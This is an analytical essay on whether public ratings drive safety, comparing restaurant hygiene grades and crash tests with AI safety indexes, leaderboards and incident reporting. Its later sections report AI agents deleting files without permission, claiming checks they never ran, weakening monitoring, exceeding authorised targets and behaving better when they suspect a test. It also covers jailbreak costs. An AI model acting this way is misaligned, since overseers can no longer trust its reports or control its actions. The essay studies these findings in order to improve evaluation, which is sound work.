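In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring many restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C near the entrance. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose by about 5%, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. The study became a leading example of how a simple public rating can protect people.

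*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the reported health benefit of Los Angeles's restaurant grades disappeared with better data and methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness there was unusually high and would have fallen anyway. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement.

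The rise in inspection scores is also hard to interpret. After the grades appeared, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Some owners may have cleaned just enough to reach 90, but inspectors may also have been reluctant to hurt a business by giving it an 89. Ho found in an earlier study that almost every restaurant in San Diego received an A, so the grades gave customers little help in choosing between them.

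Crash-test ratings have a better record. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, began testing how cars fare when the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Only three of the first 11 cars earned one of the top two ratings. By 2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those earned the top rating.

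IIHS also checked whether carmakers had made the same changes on the passenger's side, which it did not yet rate. It crashed seven small sport utility vehicles (SUVs) on that side, all of which had the top rating for the driver's side. Only one performed well enough to have earned the top rating for the passenger's side too.

The two sides of a car have the same maker, customers and sales price, so comparing them is an unusually direct way to measure a rating's effect. The comparison may slightly overstate that effect, because every car on the road has a driver but many have no passenger, and IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that was quicker. IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, which gave carmakers a reason to strengthen that side too.

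Cars with better crash ratings also protect people better in real crashes. In a separate analysis of its side-impact test, IIHS found that when another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of top-rated cars were about 70% less likely to die than drivers of the worst-rated cars. Cautious people may buy safer cars, but a careful driver can do little about being hit from the side. So carmakers that designed their cars to do well in the test also made them safer for the people inside.

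### Why some ratings helped

Crash tests work well because the easiest way to get a good rating is to build a stronger car. A surgeon could get a better rating more easily by refusing a patient than by operating better, and a government could improve its rating by changing a rule that companies ignored in practice. A rating is therefore more useful if it measures something close to the outcome people care about and if cheating is harder than improving.

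To work, a rating also has to reach people while they are choosing. New cars in the United States carry the government's crash ratings on their window stickers, and restaurants in Los Angeles post their hygiene grades at the entrance. By contrast, someone having a heart attack has little time to compare surgeons' ratings. Finally, an organisation can ignore a bad rating unless the rating makes it lose something, such as a sale, a student or an investment.

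These last two conditions increase the pressure but don't ensure that it leads to improvement. The surgeons' report cards probably harmed patients because surgeons took them seriously. If nobody had read the report cards, fewer surgeons would have had a reason to turn away very sick patients. Publicising a bad measure more widely can therefore increase the harm it does.

It also helps if the rater benefits from accuracy. Insurers pay for IIHS's tests and save money when fewer people are hurt. The World Bank needed capital from the countries it ranked, and Arena sells analyses to the companies it ranks. The China case shows how such a conflict of interest can matter when a small change in the data would please an important customer, though a conflict does not prove that a ranking is wrong.

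These conditions plausibly explain five cases, but nobody has tested them as a set. Only the crash tests clearly improved what they were meant to improve. Carmakers also had to meet legal safety standards and could face lawsuits, so that case does not show what a rating could do alone.

### How AI companies differ

Capability leaderboards meet some of these conditions. They are easy to find, and a low place may cost a company money. But they reward capability, so a leaderboard that worked as well as a crash test would lead companies to build more capable models faster. Like the passenger's side of the car or the surgeon's sickest patients, safety work matters but would not count towards the score.

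Those two examples suggest different dangers. Carmakers left the passenger's side weaker than the driver's side, but there is no sign that they made it weaker than before. The sickest heart patients received worse care because surgeons were protecting their ratings. Which danger is greater at AI companies depends on whether safety work competes with releases for staff and time, which none of these studies can show. But the surgeons' behavior is evidence that a public rating can lead professionals to sacrifice safety for a better score.

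Unlike students choosing a law school, customers can try out an AI model's capabilities before they choose. Safety is much harder for them to test, so a published safety rating could tell them more than another capability ranking. But a buyer who chooses a safer car protects their own family, while much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who never used it. Customers might therefore prefer a cheaper or more capable model even after reading that it was less safe. Pressure to make models safer would then have to come from regulators, insurers or employees.

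Researchers would also find it harder to check an AI safety rating against real outcomes than a car safety rating. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year, enough to show whether highly rated cars protect their drivers. AI companies are trying to prevent catastrophes that have not happened, so there is no comparable record. An AI model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would elsewhere, which a car cannot do.

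## Safety rankings of AI models and companies

*Safety metrics* measure how safely a model behaves or how well a company manages risk. In July 2026, xAI received a failing grade for its safety practices. In October, its model Grok 4.7 was among the top scorers in a new ranking of how well AI agents behave. Both results could be right, because the grade was based on what the company does and discloses, while the ranking was based on how its model behaved. Safety metrics could turn competition for rank towards safety if companies care about their results and can't easily improve them without becoming safer.

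### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety twice a year. It argues that competition may reward profits over safety, and it wants visible, comparable grades to create "reputational pressure" toward safety. The July edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies.

The Future of Life Institute gathers evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then grade each company in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and *existential safety* (a company's plans for keeping control of extremely capable AI). Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute publishes only the average grades.

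| Company | Score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

Letter grades can make small differences look large. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI's average was 0.02 below that. If one of the seven experts had graded it a step higher in every area, its average would have risen by about 0.05, enough to keep its C+. A single expert could not have changed the result for existential safety, where no company got better than a D+ and six of the nine failed.

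The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, measures only what companies disclose. A company can earn up to 100 points for publishing specific facts about how it built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score in December 2025 was 40, significantly lower than the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14, among the lowest scores in the index's history.

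The researchers had also changed some questions and added new companies, so the fall in the average does not mean that every company became more secretive. A high score also does not show that a company is safe, because a company could get full marks for honestly describing weak safeguards.

### Tests for models

Other organisations test a company's models instead of assessing the company itself. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models in 904 invented situations where good behaviour had a downside. In one, a user with a flawed business plan mentions having been through a startup accelerator, and the model should maintain its criticism. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each conversation from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or above counted as a pass. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest pass rate, at 90.0%, and Mistral Large 3 had the lowest, at 42.8%.

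Petrova and Burden also asked people to grade 50 of the conversations. The people's scores closely matched the AI judge's, with a correlation of 0.84. But their agreement with the judge on which specific faults a model had shown was only 0.11, where 1 is perfect. The judge may therefore be good enough to rank models but a poor guide to what a developer should fix.

Claude Opus 4.5 judged a contest in which it came second, just behind Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but Petrova and Burden found almost no bias towards Claude. Arena, by contrast, has found that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. The results may differ because Petrova and Burden's judge had to apply written criteria for each situation, which leaves less room for taste.

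The order also depends on the formula. Grok 4.1 is eighth by pass rate but would be 11th by average score.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests it answers. A test that rewarded only refusals would give full marks to a model that refused everything. The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. If the weight were twice as large in an ordinary weighted average, a model that refused everything would score 67, and one that made the right choice 90% of the time on both kinds of request would score 90.

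Artificial Analysis chose to start with harms that almost everyone condemns, so its index leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer is often a matter of judgement. The index also doesn't yet cover malicious use of tools, such as an agent running harmful commands.

For its Alignment Index, Arena compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions in which people had given an agent real work. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came first, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also near the top. Newer models generally did better than older ones, but even the best sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run.

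On 3 December, Arena added a separate ranking of how often agents carry out dangerous requests. Its staff picked 735 requests for help with hacking, fraud and invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations, and ran each one five times on each of 15 open-weight models in an isolated computer system. The models complied in about 15% of runs, according to ifeng's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small had the lowest rate, 3.6%, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash the highest, 44.2%. Models that began by using a tool complied far more often than those that began by writing a reply (26.9% against 2.1%).

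A ranking based on single tries would understate how much help an attacker could get from MiniMax's model by repeating requests. The model complied with 68.3% of the requests at least once in five tries. If each try had independently had a 44.2% chance of compliance, that figure would have been about 95%, so the model was fairly consistent, refusing some requests every time and usually granting others.

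The research organisation FAR.AI expresses a model's safety as the price of a *universal jailbreak*, a reusable trick that gets the model to answer more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported in July that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken this way for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A price is easier to understand than a score of 83, but it is only an upper limit, because a cleverer attacker may find a cheaper trick.

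### What companies did about their scores

Companies want people to think their models are safe. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model as the most intelligent and best aligned in the world. The page cites a test based on an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Tested without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%.

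This is evidence that OpenAI considers alignment a selling point, but not that a public ranking changed the model, because OpenAI designed the test itself after an embarrassing failure. It could also have chosen a test that its new model would pass.

The Transparency Index provides the best evidence that a ranking changed companies' decisions. While its 2024 edition was being prepared, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. For the 2025 edition, seven of the 13 companies wrote reports on their main models and the researchers compiled the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Companies were evidently willing to disclose information and write reports for a score, but this demands much less of them than delaying a release.

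The pressure also seems to weaken once a company has avoided a very low rank. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) suggests that the largest companies have a reason to stay off the bottom but little reason to lead. This fits the experiment in which a bad national ranking deterred investors but a good one did not clearly attract them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, not on industry-wide incentives. If the index exerted strong pressure, the companies it scores should have become more alike in how much they disclose.

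Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the AI Safety Index after publishing a more detailed safety framework, which the experts praised. Its earlier grade could have prompted this, but upcoming legal deadlines in the United States and Europe are at least as good an explanation. Four of Meta's rivals also published or updated fuller frameworks as those deadlines approached.

The clearest evidence against the index's influence is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause, even though the institute had been grading most of them since 2024. Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026 and still received the same C+ and first place in July. The experts objected, and the institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse the change. The companies might also have weakened their promises further without the index. But a company can weaken its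 promises and still advertise first place if its rivals are doing the same. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the report as a sign that voluntary safety measures are eroding before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

The institute has made a better test possible by telling each company how to raise its score with modest effort. It advised Meta, for example, to strengthen its protection of whistleblowers, and Mistral to publish a full safety framework. If companies make the recommended changes but neglect equally easy ones that the institute did not mention, the grades probably influence what they do. Researchers used the same reasoning when they compared the rated and unrated sides of a car.

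### Safety scores that track capability

A model's safety score may rise only because the model has become more capable. Ren and co-authors (2024) used the term *safetywashing* for presenting such gains as progress on safety. They combined each model's results on capability tests into a single score, then checked how closely safety scores followed it across many models. Many safety tests correlated strongly with capability, according to Petrova and Burden's summary of the result.

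TruthfulQA, one of the safety benchmarks on which more capable models tended to score better, has 817 questions designed to catch models repeating falsehoods. A model that knows more will get more of them right, however honest it is. If a safety score has a correlation of 0.9 with capability, then capability accounts for 81% of the variation in that score between models (0.9 squared), and the safety ranking adds little to the capability ranking. But Ren and co-authors found that more capable models tended to do worse on MACHIAVELLI, which measures unethical conduct and power-seeking in text-based games.

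Greater capability can make a model safer. A medical chatbot that knows more about drugs, for example, may harm fewer patients. But if a safety ranking is based on a test that rewards capability, a company can climb it by doing what it would have done anyway. The ranking then gives companies another reason to build more capable models without giving them any more reason to make those models safe.

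Newer results are more mixed. Petrova and Burden report that honesty, as measured by a later test called MASK, did not correlate with general capability. In their own results, models that behaved well in one respect usually behaved well in others. The exception was self-preservation, as models that scored higher on it tended to score lower overall. This pattern could come from careful training, but it could also reflect general capability.

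The results partly support both explanations. Alibaba's four models ranked in order of size, from 65.6% for the largest to 52.7% for the smallest, which fits the capability explanation. But Mistral's Large model did worse than its Medium and Small ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini passed 79.2% of the situations while Google's much larger Gemini 3.0 Pro passed 70.9%. Something other than capability, probably training, must explain the differences between companies.

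Arena's alignment and coding rankings also differ to some extent. GPT-6.1 Sol ranked first in the Alignment Index in October but 13th in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) on 22 November. Part of the gap is due to timing, because Claude Fable 5.2, which led the coding table by 107 points, came out after the Alignment Index.

A test can also have the opposite problem and become too easy to distinguish between models. In Princeton HAL's *Safety on GAIA*, agents that completed between 20.0% and 74.7% of their tasks all received a perfect safety score of 1.00. Safety scores were therefore not strongly linked to capability among these agents, but only because the test found almost nothing wrong with any of them. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* marks a well-known set of 400 harmful requests as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

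### When a model suspects a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that somebody may be testing it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK's AISI reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.5% of the cases it identifies as tests and in 5% of all other cases. If it identifies 96% of tests, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 5%, or about 0.7%. If it never mistakes real use for a test, its rate there is 5%, about seven times as high. A second model that never identifies tests and misbehaves in 2% of cases everywhere would rank below the first, although customers would be safer with it.

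Recognising a test takes some skill, so this is another way a safety score can rise with capability. However, the 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because it suspected a test. A model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would have otherwise. AISI's figure mainly shows how hard it would be to find out whether suspicion changed the model's behaviour, since only 4% of cases are left for comparison.

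Researchers can partly avoid the problem by studying work that people gave to agents for their own purposes. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 transcripts of such work. In a public collection of coding sessions, agents seriously oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions and seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission in 1.9%. But the results cannot fairly rank the models, because each model worked on different, non-random sessions. People may give the best model the hardest jobs, for example, which gives it more chances to fail.

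Arena also uses real work, but far more of it, with 90,000 sessions, or about 3,300 per model on average. That is enough to measure common faults such as false claims, but not to rule out rare disasters. At 95% confidence, a model with no catastrophic failures in 3,300 sessions could still have one in about every 1,100, and an agent that runs millions of times a day would complete 1,100 runs within minutes.

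### Why counting incidents punishes honesty

Ranking companies by the real incidents they publish, rather than by tests, could penalize disclosure. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Such a ranking would place OpenAI well below a company that had published none, even though Arena had put an OpenAI model first in its Alignment Index on 8 October.

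The two facts are compatible because most of the 19 cases dated from May or June and probably involved earlier models, while Arena tested a recent one on ordinary users' tasks. Even for the same model and period, the number of published incidents depends on how many the company finds and what share of them it publishes. Suppose company A finds 30 of its 40 incidents and publishes them all, while company B finds 10 of its 100 and publishes five. B looks six times as safe as A, although it had two and a half times as many incidents.

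The number of incidents a company reports depends on how thoroughly it searches for them, and a company that never looked would report none. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search had missed some, and a fourth incident came to light in August while staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

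If customers or officials punished companies for each published incident, companies could most easily improve their records by searching less for incidents. A rating could instead reward companies for searching, by scoring how many transcripts they examined, how quickly they told the people affected and whether an outsider checked the work. The Future of Life Institute already does some of this. Its July report credits OpenAI for regularly publishing accounts of how people misuse its systems.

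Such a rating could let a company with terrible incidents score well by describing them thoroughly. Outside testers provide a partial check. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI itself revealed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests, so the companies did not decide whether the public heard about it. But relying on outside testers makes untested companies look free of incidents, so it works only if the testers examine every important developer.

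### Changing how rankings appear

Leaderboards can show safety scores next to capability scores. Artificial Analysis now charts one against the other, and Arena lists alignment alongside coding and other work. Showing the effects of safeguards can also make capability rankings fairer. In its index of defensive cybersecurity, Artificial Analysis (2026) shows tasks that a safety block prevented separately from successes. Without this distinction, a model with strict safeguards would look worse at defensive cybersecurity, and its developer would have a reason to loosen them.

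But readers can ignore the extra safety column. Someone choosing a coding agent may sort the table by coding score and look at nothing else, especially if an unsafe model would harm strangers. Arena could make the safety score harder to ignore by refusing to rank models that score below some minimum on safety. It should still publish those models' capability scores, because officials need to know when a dangerous model is highly capable.

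Rankings could group models into bands instead of giving each an exact rank. If Arena had put September's ten highest-scoring text models, whose scores spanned 15 points, in a single top band, a company would have gained nothing by moving from fourth to second. Bands might also end the cycle of tuning in Chen and colleagues' game. With a fixed threshold, the weaker company may still tune its model to reach the top band, but the stronger one has no reason to respond because it stays in that band anyway.

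Near the edge of a band, a small difference in score can decide which band a company or model falls in, as with OpenAI's 2.28, and wide bands can hide large differences. In EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, every model from second place to sixteenth has a B, with scores from 79 down to 65. It would be better to draw the lines where the data can support them. In Petrova and Burden's test, 78% of pairs of models differed by more than chance could easily explain, but many neighbours in the middle of the table did not. Those neighbours could share a band. Drawing bands this way works less well for a threshold in a law or contract, which has to stay in the same place when new models arrive.

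Leaderboards could also delay publishing capability results, for example by three months. Investors and journalists would then have less reason to react to every change at the top. But rivals would learn almost as much as before, since they can test a model the day it is released. The developer's own claims would also replace the missing results, and these are usually less reliable than Arena's scores. OpenAI's response to a false rumour about the Millennium problems suggests that inaccurate information can provoke at least as strong a reaction as accurate information.

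Arena could avoid much of this problem by withholding a new model's score only until its developer had published the results of its safety tests. In 2025, Google would then have had to publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro before the model could take first place, instead of three weeks afterwards. A company in a hurry might write a thin report to get its score, so Arena would need a short list of what the report must contain. Arena would also have to be willing to displease the companies that buy its evaluations.

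### Verified pauses, purchasing and law

None of these changes would let a company find out whether a rival had slowed down, which it needs to know if it is willing to do the same. An outside evaluator could verify a rival's claim that it had slowed down. For instance, Anthropic could let METR's staff confirm that it had not started pretraining its next model before January. Verified information about rivals has become more valuable as companies have made their safety promises depend on what their rivals do. A company that may relax its safeguards when a competitor is careless should have to show that the competitor is careless.

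It is hard to prove that a company has stopped some of its work, because it could train a model in a data centre that the evaluator doesn't know about, or pause one kind of work and speed up another. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so a true statement about pretraining might mean little. The evaluator could deal with shifts between kinds of work by reporting the company's total use of computing power for research, which is harder to rearrange than a schedule. Detecting hidden data centres would probably require help from chipmakers, power companies or governments. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, slightly faster news of a stop can also make a race worse, so a slow or occasional report might not be a safe first step.

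Buyers and governments could attach consequences to safety scores, and there are hints that this kind of pressure works. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies that sell mainly to other businesses are considerably more transparent. They earned around five times as many points as the rest on questions about how they built their models. Perhaps business customers ask more questions before they buy. Wan and colleagues also found that companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored above average. In both cases, though, companies that were already open may have been more likely to sell to businesses or sign the code.

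Existing safety scores are a poor basis for awarding contracts. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the index's grades do not certify how safely a given model performs in use. A hospital that bought only from companies with a C or better would not know from the grade whether a model invents drug doses. It could use the grades to decide which suppliers to question, then test each model on the hospital's own tasks.

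A minimum standard may suit regulation better than a ranking. Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a minimum standard that includes only defences already used by at least one leading developer. A company can hardly call a requirement impossible when a competitor already meets it. Such a standard would push the least careful companies to catch up with the others, whereas safety promises that depend on what rivals do can lead careful companies to do less. But a standard based on current practice cannot require more than the best company already does, and the highest grade any company has for existential safety is a D+.

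Once companies need a certain score to sell a model, they will tune their models to the test. The US government has avoided this by keeping its framework for evaluating advanced models secret (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). But secrecy also prevents outsiders from noticing if the test measures the wrong thing or if officials have favoured a company. The government could publish what a model has to achieve and how officials will score it, and keep only the test questions secret, as examination boards do.
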